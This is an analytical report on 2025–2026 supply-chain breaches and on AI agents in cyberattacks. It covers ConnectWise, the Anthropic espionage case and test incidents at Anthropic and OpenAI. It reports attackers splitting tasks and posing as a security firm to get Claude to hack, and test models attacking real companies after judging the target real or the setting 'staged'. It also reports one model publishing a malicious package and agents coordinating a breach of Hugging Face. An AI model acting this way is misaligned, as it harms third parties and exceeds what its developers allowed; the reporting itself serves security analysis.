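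Nobody has found out where the tokens came from. Mandiant found no sign that they had leaked from Gainsight, but Gainsight's logs went back only one year, so they would not cover a theft in 2023. Parameswaran says the tokens may have come from outside the company, though Gainsight planned its response as if they had come from its own systems.

According to TechCrunch's *Google says hackers stole data from 200 companies following Gainsight breach*, the hackers gave another explanation, claiming that they had reached Gainsight through the Drift breach. If so, one theft of credentials led to another. The claim is possible but unproven. Gainsight was one of the affected Drift customers, but the Drift thefts took place in August 2025, and a fresh theft from Gainsight at that time should have produced recent tokens. The intruders could have used Drift to reach an old copy of the tokens that someone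 had kept, but Gainsight did not find the set in its current systems or its backups.

The old tokens still worked because nobody had set them to expire. Parameswaran says this was common across the industry because short-lived tokens can break integrations and interrupt automated work. Gainsight's new tokens renew themselves every few hours. The desire for convenience soon returned. *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQs* (Krempges, 2025), a running log for Gainsight's customers, records that in January 2026 customers found Salesforce was requiring them to reapprove the connection every 30 days. Gainsight argued that its automatic renewal made this unnecessary, and Salesforce dropped the requirement the same month.

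The precautions disrupted customers who had lost no data. Salesforce did not approve reconnection until 10 December, three weeks after it cut Gainsight off, and each customer's administrators then had to authorise the link again. HubSpot, Gong and Zendesk, which make other business software, also paused their connections, and some of these stayed off for another week or two. Google disabled its link too, so people who signed in to Gainsight with a Google account could not get in. FINRA, which regulates brokerage firms in the United States, advised firms to replace any keys or passwords they had stored in Salesforce fields that Gainsight could read.

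### From LiteLLM to Mercor and Claude Mythos

In 2026, a compromised software package led to the theft of a company's data, and the stolen data reportedly helped people access a restricted AI model. There is good evidence that the package led to the theft, but weaker evidence that the data helped people access the model.

LiteLLM is a free package that lets a program use hundreds of language models through one interface. Programs that use it often hold keys for paid AI services. On 24 March 2026, someone published two altered versions that stole secrets from the machines where people installed them. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the problem to PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, describes the attack in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

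Accounts differ on how long the versions were available. LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief put it at about 40 minutes (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). NHS Digital, which sends security alerts to England's health service, gave times that are three hours apart. Even 40 minutes can be enough, because many companies' systems install new versions automatically. Companies that ran LiteLLM's official ready-made image were not affected, because it used fixed versions of its packages rather than fetching the newest ones.

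LiteLLM believed the attackers had come in through Trivy, a security scanner it ran as part of its release process, according to *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a copy of the warning from METU, a Turkish university. LiteLLM stopped publishing new versions while it investigated. It released a clean version on 30 March, using a new build process that kept the stages separate, according to its *Security Update* (2026).

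Mercor, a company valued at $10 billion, supplies training data to AI developers, including Anthropic. It confirmed a major data breach (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*) and tied it to LiteLLM. A hacking gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data. According to TechNadu's *Mercor AI Cyberattack Tied to LiteLLM Project Compromise, Lapsus$ Claims Breach*, the data may have included 939 gigabytes of source code, a user database, and about three terabytes of files with video interviews and passports. The gang published a sample containing internal chat messages. Mercor did not immediately answer questions from The Record about the gang's claims.

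Researchers had blamed the LiteLLM attack on TeamPCP, the group they later linked to the TanStack worm. TeamPCP's connection with Lapsus$ was unclear, and one group may have passed access to the other. That would affect estimates of how much labour an attack needs, because a group that steals more credentials than it can use could sell or give them to others.

The last link concerns Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because it could find and exploit software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* relays a Bloomberg report that a small group of unauthorised people had used the model. They reportedly guessed where Anthropic had put it online because they had learned from the Mercor data how the company named its earlier models. They gave it only simple tasks, such as making websites, so that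 Anthropic would not notice them.

However, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access to the company's services. Tom's Hardware writes that Anthropic "was breached because of a breach at Mercor", which overstates the role of the stolen data. The Mercor data provided a useful hint for finding the right address, but the group seems to have needed the member's existing access to get in.

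| Link in the chain | Who has stated it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy to LiteLLM | LiteLLM | The project's own belief, stated while it was still investigating |
| LiteLLM to Mercor | Mercor | Confirmed |
| Mercor's data to Lapsus$ | Lapsus$ | Claimed by the gang, which published a sample |
| Mercor's data to Mythos | Bloomberg, relayed by Tom's Hardware | Reported; a contractor's access also played a part |

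Tom's Hardware also repeats an allegation that fake security credentials from Delve, a compliance firm, contributed to the LiteLLM breach, but LiteLLM gave a different cause.

### Where people set the pace

In three cases, the first warning came from outside the company. Microsoft alerted Commvault, Salesforce alerted Gainsight, and FutureSearch reported the LiteLLM package. Salesloft says it detected the Drift problem itself, but only two days after the last known theft. Vendors have difficulty noticing this kind of intrusion because someone with a stolen token sends requests directly to Salesforce, without going through the vendor's systems. Gainsight found nothing in its logs that matched the November activity. Salesforce receives the requests and can compare them with the integration's normal traffic.

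Cloudflare published the most detailed record of what the Drift intruder did. The intrusion into its Salesforce system lasted about 109 hours. The intruder first logged in late on 12 August and came back the next day to see how the support records were organised. On 14 August, the intruder counted accounts and users and checked how much data the system would let one connection request. After nearly 48 hours of inactivity, the intruder returned on 16 August to count the support records, and the next morning exported them all in just over three minutes.

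A person was probably making decisions during those 109 hours, but not all of that time can be counted as work. The requests Cloudflare lists for 14 August came in three bursts, hours apart, and the longest lasted about 20 seconds. A script could have produced each burst. In between, the intruder may have been asleep, reading the results or busy with other victims, of whom there were possibly hundreds in the same eleven days. The intrusion Darktrace recorded took only one minute. Perhaps the intruder let the program run unattended against most companies and gave more attention to a few, such as Cloudflare, whose records were likely to contain other companies' keys.

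An AI agent could have shortened the gaps between the bursts, but it could hardly have improved on a three-minute export. It might have made more difference afterwards, in working through the stolen text. Finding strings that look like keys is already easy to automate; the intruder used a free scanning program, and Cloudflare wrote its own tools. Someone then has to work out what each key opens, whether it still works, and whether the account behind it is worth the risk of entering. As far as Cloudflare could tell, nobody had misused any of the 104 tokens by the time it replaced them, at least eight days after the theft. The intruder may have lacked the time to look into them, wanted to sell them, or had more valuable keys to try first.

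The delay in the Gainsight case is even harder to interpret. The intruders tested about 250 tokens in one day and then waited 25 days before using them. They may have been choosing targets or waiting for a convenient moment. Nobody knows how long they had held the file before the tests.

The defenders' delays are easier to explain, because each company had to investigate before it could warn the next. Salesloft revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August, three days after the theft from Cloudflare. This did not disable the 104 tokens in the stolen support requests, which could still open customers' accounts until Cloudflare found them in the text and replaced them. Cloudflare heard about the problem on 23 August and began its full investigation two days later. It formally notified all its affected customers on 2 September, 16 days after the intruder had copied their support requests.

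## Attacks in which AI agents used vendor access

The October 2026 compromise of ConnectWise resembles the 2025 Commvault case. In both, intruders targeted the credentials that a backup vendor uses to sign in to its customers' Microsoft 365 tenants. In the ConnectWise attack, according to Microsoft, AI agents tried the credentials in one tenant after another and did some of the intruders' work inside them.

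### The ConnectWise Cloud Backup compromise

Cloud Backup, formerly SkyKick, copies data from Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Managed service providers get it from ConnectWise and connect it to their clients' tenants. Like other backup services, it signs in to each tenant as an application with broad permissions.

ConnectWise first noticed suspicious activity in its network on Thursday, 15 October, according to Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: Chinese State Actor Used AI to Compromise ConnectWise Tenants*. Two days later it found that someone had gained access to the identities of applications in its Cloud Backup environment, and it took the service offline. The intruders used those identities to try to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants. Employees' phone codes did not stop them, because applications sign in without such codes.

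Microsoft's researchers, quoted by Kapko (2026) in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, reported that after signing in to some tenants, the agents explored the directory, which lists a tenant's users, groups and applications. The agents also changed applications' credentials and made changes involving identities, groups and privileged roles.

ConnectWise can replace its own stolen credentials, but a credential that the intruder adds to another application in a customer's tenant is outside its control and keeps working. According to Burke, Microsoft warned that such changes could remain as a backdoor after the original application was secure again. Each customer or its provider therefore had to search the tenant for changes.

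ConnectWise found no sign that anyone had compromised the stored backups, which it keeps encrypted and isolated. As in the Commvault case, that finding does not cover the live mailboxes. A few days after the shutdown, ConnectWise's technology chief told Burke that the company was still working with providers to find out whether anyone had accessed data in their clients' tenants.

Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state that has been stealing data since 2021. The group usually gets in by guessing passwords or exploiting flaws in internet-facing systems. Once inside a cloud account, it adds credentials to existing applications and uses them to copy email. The changes in the tenants of ConnectWise's customers fit this pattern.

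The attribution is based at least partly on network addresses. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that the addresses ConnectWise published matched ones Microsoft had seen in its own investigations. IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026) adds that one of these addresses belonged to a machine that had been guessing passwords elsewhere in the preceding days. This is good evidence that the same people ran both operations. Linking them to the Chinese state depends on what Microsoft knows about the group, which outsiders can't easily check. It is also unclear how the group got control of ConnectWise's applications, because the press accounts of Microsoft's findings begin after that point.

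The agents came from ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. ARTEX coordinates several agents, which can run on any AI model, and keeps a shared map of the systems and weaknesses they discover. Its developer published it on GitHub earlier in 2026. On 8 October, after attackers had used it against South Korean banks, the developer complained of misuse and announced that the project would become closed source and get no more updates. This did not remove the copies people already had. Storm-0940 had been using ARTEX since at least September, and the ConnectWise attack became public a week after the announcement.

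### What the figures measure

Much of the coverage led with numbers, and several of them describe different operations.

| Figure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 151,000 failed logins, with a peak of 2,900 a minute | Password guessing against 327 accounts at eight organisations, 10–14 October | No account opened |
| More than 2,250 tenants | Attempts to sign in with ConnectWise's application credentials | Microsoft gave no number of successes |
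| More than 1,000 tenants | The sign-in activity that Huntress saw | More than 300 apparent successes |
| Less than three hours | Time from first targeting an organisation to privileged access, in several attacks since September | Most of the group's targeting failed |

The figure of 2,900 a minute is the hardest to interpret, because Microsoft used it twice. Kapko reports it as the peak rate of failures in the password guessing. He also reports Microsoft's statement that ARTEX let the group reach over 2,250 tenants, at 2,900 attempted sign-ins a minute. The two operations could have had the same top speed if the same program ran both. Otherwise the match would be an odd coincidence, and a single measurement may have been reported for both operations.

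The rate has little bearing on the tenant sign-ins, because guessing a password takes many attempts on each account, while an intruder with a working application credential needs only one attempt per tenant. At 2,900 attempts a minute, a program could try all 2,250 tenants in 47 seconds. The rate was also far from typical of the guessing. According to Greig, more than 111,000 of the failures came on 11 October, an average of about 77 a minute over that day.

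The password guessing targeted only eight organisations and opened no accounts. *A password spray hit 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants* (Rojas, 2026) treats the two operations as one, and its summary wrongly states that the group breached all 2,250 tenants. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* separates them and correctly describes the 2,250 as attempts.

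Huntress has the closest thing to a count of successful intrusions. Jonathan Semon, an analyst there, told Burke that more than 300 of the sign-ins it saw appeared to succeed, but that some of those tenants did not have the application. Signing in to a tenant without the application would have given the intruders no access. Among the tenants Huntress could see, the intruders could therefore use fewer than its figure suggests, but there may be others it could not see. Microsoft added that even a sign-in that gave access does not show that anyone took data. Dustin Bolander, who runs a company that sells a management tool for Microsoft 365, believes that some customers have not yet noticed a breach and that nobody will ever know the total.

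The three-hour figure comes from a wider campaign, in which Storm-0940 used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations, including government bodies, defence firms, banks and think tanks. Greig applies the figure to the campaign as a whole. Coker also lists ConnectWise among the organisations where the group gained privileged access, "often" in less than three hours, but doesn't give a time for ConnectWise. The figure describes the group's faster successful attacks. Without a typical time or a count of the attacks that took days, the group's usual speed is unknown.

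### What the agents added

Microsoft says agents allow attackers to "scale their operations exponentially". In the ConnectWise case, it says ARTEX sped up the scanning, the password guessing and the use of the stolen application credentials. Microsoft has some interest in this account because it sells defences against such attacks and its own sign-in service accepted the stolen credentials, although it told customers that no flaw in its products was responsible.

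An attack's speed and scale are weak evidence that the attacker used AI agents, because scripts can provide both. In 2025, the Drift intruder used an ordinary program to export data from possibly hundreds of companies in eleven days. An attacker can try one stolen credential in 2,250 tenants with a list of the tenants and a short loop.

Measurements of ARTEX support the same conclusion. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* describes attackers who ran more than 270 commands in an hour with its help, or about one every 13 seconds. A language model could plausibly keep that pace while reading each result before choosing the next command, but few people could sustain it for an hour. The rate of 2,900 login attempts a minute, or about 48 a second, is more than 600 times as fast. Several agents working in parallel would come closer to that rate but hardly reach it. If an agent was involved in those logins,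 it probably started a script and let it run.

The password guessing also shows little sign of judgement. Nearly 98% of the responses were lockouts, according to Microsoft's figures in Greig's report. Microsoft 365 temporarily locks an account after several wrong passwords and rejects further attempts, even one with the right password, so about 148,000 of the 151,000 attempts could not have worked. Forty-eight accounts each received more than 1,000 failures. A person who looked at the results would have slowed down or stopped, and an agent that adjusts its plan to what it finds should have done the same.

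Storm-0940 used to be much stealthier. Microsoft's *Chinese threat actor Storm-0940 uses credentials from password spray attacks from a covert network* (2024) describes how the group got passwords from a network of hijacked routers. In about 80% of cases, that network tried each account only once a day, which avoids lockouts and draws little attention. Perhaps the group decided in 2026 that speed mattered more than secrecy, or perhaps it handed the job to software without instructing it to avoid detection.

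Agents are more likely to have made a difference after sign-in. Tenants differ in who holds the powerful roles, which other applications they use and which data is worth stealing, and an agent can adapt to these differences. If the intruders gained access on 15 October, when ConnectWise noticed them, they had about two days before the shutdown, too little time for a small team to explore hundreds of tenants by hand. They may have had longer, since IntelFusions advised customers to search their records back to 1 October where they could.

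Even here, a script could have done some of the work. When a vendor's application asks every customer for the same permissions, an intruder who signs in as that application has much the same access to each customer. The intruder also uses Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs read and change data in Microsoft 365, which works the same way in every tenant. A script could list the applications in a tenant, pick one with broad permissions and add a credential to it. Storm-0940 had been adding credentials to applications for years and could have automated the step without a language model. Shared vendor access therefore gives an intruder many victims at once but leaves less for an agent to work out. Agents may well add more when each victim has a different network and the intruder has to find a separate way into each.

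Comparing tenants would help to settle the matter. If the intruders made the same changes in the same order everywhere, a script would explain them. Choices that depended on what each tenant contained, or a new approach after a step failed, would point to an agent or a person. Microsoft's statements, as Kapko and Greig quote them, list the kinds of change but don't compare tenants or give the number in which the intruders made changes. The SolarWinds and Kaseya attackers followed up on only a few in every thousand of the customers they could have reached, so a much higher share at ConnectWise would suggest that agents had supplied labour that earlier intruders lacked.

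Huntress observed the attack independently, because it monitors many of the affected tenants. In *AI, Scripts, Operator*, the company describes what it saw as "scripted tooling, steered by an operator" and considers this consistent with Microsoft's finding that an AI agent drove the attack. That is a modest claim, because an agent that writes and runs scripts leaves much the same traces as a person who does so. The software labels that IntelFusions lists for the sign-ins also belong to common programming tools that either might use.

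Huntress had been more sceptical a year earlier. Its *Reflecting on AI in 2025* argues that AI cannot make up for an attacker's lack of skill. In one of its cases, an intruder at a non-profit ran an AI-written script meant to steal credentials from Veeam's backup software, and the script failed. This is fair evidence about people who paste in code they can't repair, but weaker evidence about agents that run a script, see the error and fix it, or about the stronger models of 2026. It also applies less well to Storm-0940, which already knew how to do everything Microsoft describes, because agents mainly save such a group time and staff.

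A person probably directed the attack, with scripts doing the fast, repetitive parts and agents connecting the steps and handling at least some of the follow-up. Using agents this way would still help the attackers, but much less than Bolander's claim that hackers with AI now move "1,000 times faster" implies. He gave no measurement to support that claim.

Huntress describes ARTEX intrusions as noisy, with signs that defenders can spot. Storm-0940 made 151,000 failed logins and then used the same machine against ConnectWise's customers, which helped Microsoft connect the logins to the attacks on customers. ConnectWise shut down the service within days of the first alarm, whereas the SolarWinds intruders went unnoticed for almost nine months. An intruder who needs only a few hours may accept early discovery, particularly if the credentials added during the intrusion continue to work.

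### Anthropic's 2025 espionage report

The usual benchmark for how much of an attack AI can carry out is a case Anthropic described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). In September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

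The attackers connected Claude to ordinary penetration-testing tools. They divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and told the model it was helping a security firm with a legitimate test. Claude then examined the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it obtained. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from exploring a system to breaking in.

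Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers. It sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as secret, so people had to check its results. Anthropic considered these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. At the busiest times, the model made several requests a second, which is faster than the ARTEX intrusions Huntress measured but well below 48 a second.

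The evidence that AI took part is unusually direct, because Anthropic could read the attackers' instructions and the model's replies. Outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's account for the rest. Some security researchers complained that the report left out the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other companies look for the same group. The 80 to 90% figure is also hard to interpret, since one human decision about whom to attack may matter more than hundreds of automated steps.

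Anthropic described attacks on the targets' own systems and mentioned no route through a vendor. Storm-0940 tried about 75 times as many tenants as the earlier group had targets, but it could do so because ConnectWise's credentials were valid for many customers. The larger number therefore does not show greater autonomy. Microsoft's phrase "little needed human interaction", which many reports repeated, describes what ARTEX can do. Kapko and Greig report no estimate from Microsoft of how often people intervened in the ConnectWise attack.

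When Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign, it banned the accounts and warned the organisations affected. But ARTEX can work with any model, including one that attackers run on their own machines. If they do, no AI company can see their instructions or cut them off, and investigators have to work out what the agents did from the victims' records.

### Other attacks in autumn 2026

Igor Tsyganskiy, an executive vice president at Microsoft, wrote that ConnectWise was "one of many" victims and that a wave of AI-driven attacks had been under way since early October. The cases that others have reported vary widely in how well investigators can show that AI took part and in whether a vendor's access was involved.

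The best evidence comes from the attacks on South Korean banks. The security company Zscaler examined the working files of the attacker, a Chinese-speaking person or group motivated by money. According to IntelFusions, the files included instructions given to AI models from 4 August to 4 October 2026. The attacker ran ARTEX alongside Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and xAI's Grok. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, made the first attempt at a target, and the attacker then told GLM, another Chinese model, to look for gaps in DeepSeek's work. The instructions mentioned targets in 19 countries and territories.

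These files show an operator using agents for judgement that a fixed script can't provide. One model reviewed another's work and looked for what it had missed. If an attacker divides the work among models from five companies, each company sees only part of it, and that part may look like an ordinary security test.

The files show that ARTEX's users sometimes relied on it for more than running scripts quickly. They do not prove how the ConnectWise attackers worked, because Microsoft does not connect this operator to Storm-0940. The bank attacks do not seem to have depended on a vendor's access. Coker, citing the security company CrowdStrike, reports that the attacker used ARTEX to find flaws in the financial organisations and break into particular services, and then stole data.

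*AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) groups together breaches that three software vendors disclosed in early November. WorkOS supplies login systems to other software companies, and Northflank runs customers' programs in the cloud. Trigger.dev had already lost code after the Shai-Hulud worm infected an engineer's machine a year earlier. An intruder in any of these companies might be able to reach its customers, but a breach at a vendor does not by itself show that the intruder used it to attack them.

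The term "AI-linked" covers two things here. Arghire writes that hackers have been using AI-assisted tools to speed up their attacks and stealing tokens for AI services. Thieves use such tokens to run language models at the victim's expense, a practice known as LLM-jacking. AI is the target of these thefts, and a person with a simple script could carry them out. The label alone therefore does not show that an agent broke into any of the three companies. The two may become connected, however, because agents use a lot of paid computing, and a stolen token would let an attacker run them on someone else's account.

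| Attack | Use of a vendor's access | Evidence that AI took part |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | None described; the group attacked its targets directly | Strong: Anthropic could read the instructions and the replies |
| South Korean banks, 2026 | None described; the attacker exploited flaws in the banks' own services | Strong: Zscaler found the operator's instructions |
| ConnectWise, October 2026 | Yes: application credentials, tried in more than 2,250 tenants | Fairly strong that agents took part, weaker on what they did: Microsoft's finding, with which Huntress's data are consistent |
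| WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev, autumn 2026 | Possible, as all three are vendors | Weak: the "AI-linked" label may refer only to stolen AI tokens |

Investigators have thus read the attackers' instructions only when the attackers targeted their victims directly. For ConnectWise, the one attack in the table that clearly used a vendor's access, the public evidence comes from sign-in records and changes in customers' tenants. From this kind of evidence, investigators can tell when an application signed in and what it changed, but seldom whether a person, a script or a model chose the next step.

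## AI agents that broke into real companies during tests

People who test AI agents usually have better evidence than the ConnectWise investigators had, because they can read the commands an agent ran and often the reasoning it wrote beforehand. In three cases that became public in 2026, agents broke into real companies during tests. Cathedral, a security start-up, deliberately attacked a real company under a programme that invited such attempts. Anthropic and OpenAI meant to test their models' hacking skills on practice systems, and learned only afterwards that the models had attacked real ones.

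### Cathedral's test of Anthropic

Cathedral, which sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, sent its agents against Anthropic under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outside researchers for finding security weaknesses. Cathedral disclosed the results in October 2026, and the Washington Post reviewed a draft of its report. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Post's story, the agents found a way in in less than 12 hours. They used flaws in business software made by other companies, which Anthropic and other firms use for administration and sales. Through this software they reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and workplace chat messages about advanced AI models.

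*Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed the break-in. Anthropic said the researchers got into a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems. These held business contacts at customers and partners, and some basic user account records. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach users' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

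The 12 hours do not include the several days Cathedral spent trying to break into Anthropic's own software. According to Anthropic, Cathedral turned to the vendors' products only after those attempts failed. If that is right, the same testers failed to break into a company directly and then got in through its vendors within half a day. Few cases allow such a close comparison, but this is only one case, and the account comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its own software withstood the attack. The testers may also have learned something from the failed attempts that helped them later, and it is unclear how much Cathedral's staff guided the agents.

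Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It then disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed they had fixed it, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. Anthropic responded much faster than Salesloft did to the Drift thefts, but the agents still had time to read salary details and internal messages. A thief who exported data as quickly as the Drift intruder did might well have finished before Anthropic cut off access.

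Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about the test's implications and Cathedral's conduct. In its draft, Cathedral described a serious gap between what attackers can now do and the defences around America's most vulnerable technology, and said weaknesses in ordinary business software "should be a wake-up call for every company in America". Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, had not fully followed the programme's rules and had not disclosed everything it did inside Anthropic's systems. Cathedral said it had followed good practice by accessing as little data as possible.

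The complaint about disclosure matters because a company that has found only some of an intruder's activity needs the tester's full record to know what else to check. The rules themselves are awkward when the weakness is in a vendor's product. Anthropic's general policy for outside researchers, for instance, excludes systems that third parties own or operate. Cathedral may have worked under different terms, but no company can give researchers permission to attack systems that belong to somebody else. Tests of a company's security may therefore leave out its vendors' systems.

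The Post asked Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, to review the report. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He believed that every company struggles with the risk from outside applications that connect to its systems. But he also thought the test exposed shortcomings in how Anthropic managed its vendors, and that Anthropic could have done better. This division of blame seems fair, because the vendors had flaws to fix but Anthropic had decided which of its systems their software could reach.

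Both sides have reasons to present the test their way. Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack, and investors value it at $1.4 billion. According to 凤凰网, three federal agencies had recently signed contracts with it. Gavin Kliger, one of its founders, was previously the Pentagon's chief data officer. Yildirim writes that he reportedly had a part in the Pentagon's public falling-out with Anthropic. Cathedral did not name the vendors, for security reasons, so outsiders can't check how hard the flaws were to find. Neither side disputes that the agents got in through vendors' software.

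### Three organisations that Claude attacked by mistake

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. It buys some of these exercises from Irregular, a company that builds them and helps run them. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic's instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company knew.

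Anthropic discovered the break-ins only because OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Across six of those runs, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and told Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July.

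In four of the six runs, an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked the same company. Irregular had invented a practice target whose name matched a real website. When Claude had trouble reaching the practice target, it found the real company and attacked that instead. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, Claude eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on. Twice it wrote that the real company must be part of the exercise.

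An internal Anthropic test model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. It stopped on its own once it recognized that the application was unrelated to the exercise.

In the remaining run, Claude Mythos 5 found a document in the practice environment that told a fictional company's programmers to install a Python package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry that had also carried the altered versions of LiteLLM. Publishing it took considerable effort, including several failed attempts to get a phone number for the account it needed. Early on, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026.

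PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to look for malware. The package stole the company's credentials from the scanner, and Claude used them to get into more of the company's infrastructure.

An AI agent carried out this small supply-chain compromise from start to finish. Claude's package had no users, unlike those the Shai-Hulud worms infected, but fifteen systems still ran it, probably because automated scanners pick up new packages. Claude did not know the security company existed when it published the package. The company was vulnerable because a machine it used to run suspicious code held credentials for other systems.

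By 30 July Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April. Claude had mostly used basic methods, such as trying weak passwords, and Anthropic says Claude found and exploited no complex flaws. An ordinary criminal could probably have used the same openings. The incidents are therefore a reasonable test of how long an intrusion can go unnoticed where defences are poor, though a poor test of whether agents can defeat good defences.

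The misunderstanding with Irregular was a failure between a customer and its supplier. Unlike in the ConnectWise attack, the customer's agents attacked third parties through the supplier's systems. But like a backup vendor's customers, Anthropic had relied on something it had not checked. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have tested the internet connections beforehand and monitored the runs live. It said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* quotes Irregular as calling for "closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem".

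In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered other people's systems in January. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company did not find the incident until August, after an automated search of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million for closer review. The same partner had built all four tests, so The Next Web blames test suppliers more than the models. It also reports that Anthropic's partners must now meet certain requirements before they run unreleased models without safeguards.

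Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that by 1 September the company attributed them partly to misalignment. In its later assessment, Anthropic named two faults in the models: "recklessness", a tendency to continue a task even when doing so could cause harm, and "biased reasoning", interpreting the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

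The later explanation fits better. If a false belief about the internet were the whole cause, Opus 4.7 should have stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions another case that the misunderstanding can't explain. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the testers deliberately put Mythos 5 online, and it took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

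### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and the datasets used to train and test them. Much of the AI industry depends on it, including OpenAI, one of its customers.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a practice program. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and others used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how that isolation failed and the agents were able to communicate with one another and reach the internet.

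OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which independently evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and one agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents refused to join, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

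The agents started with credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, then exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the company's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for several other services, including its internal messaging. In under 13 hours, they went from a single server to administrator-level control in more than one part of the network.

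A break-in at a supplier is most dangerous when the intruder can change what customers receive. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the company's public models or datasets. The agents did alter one private code repository and propose a change to it, but the change never reached the live service. They also read some private datasets and downloaded a private file of security tests from a customer's account, so the intrusion reached at least one customer. But the agents were looking for information about their own test and had no reason to pursue Hugging Face's other customers.

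Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. It uses a language model to sort important security signals from routine ones, and SecurityBrief UK reports that connections between these signals exposed the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it published its disclosure on 16 July and reported the intrusion to the police.

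The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, but only because the agents had broken into part of OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

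OpenAI had earlier warnings. It admits in its report that in late May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but decided that they did not need to stop it. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service, which OpenAI repaired before resuming the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The delay came more from people misunderstanding the alerts they saw than from a lack of alerts.

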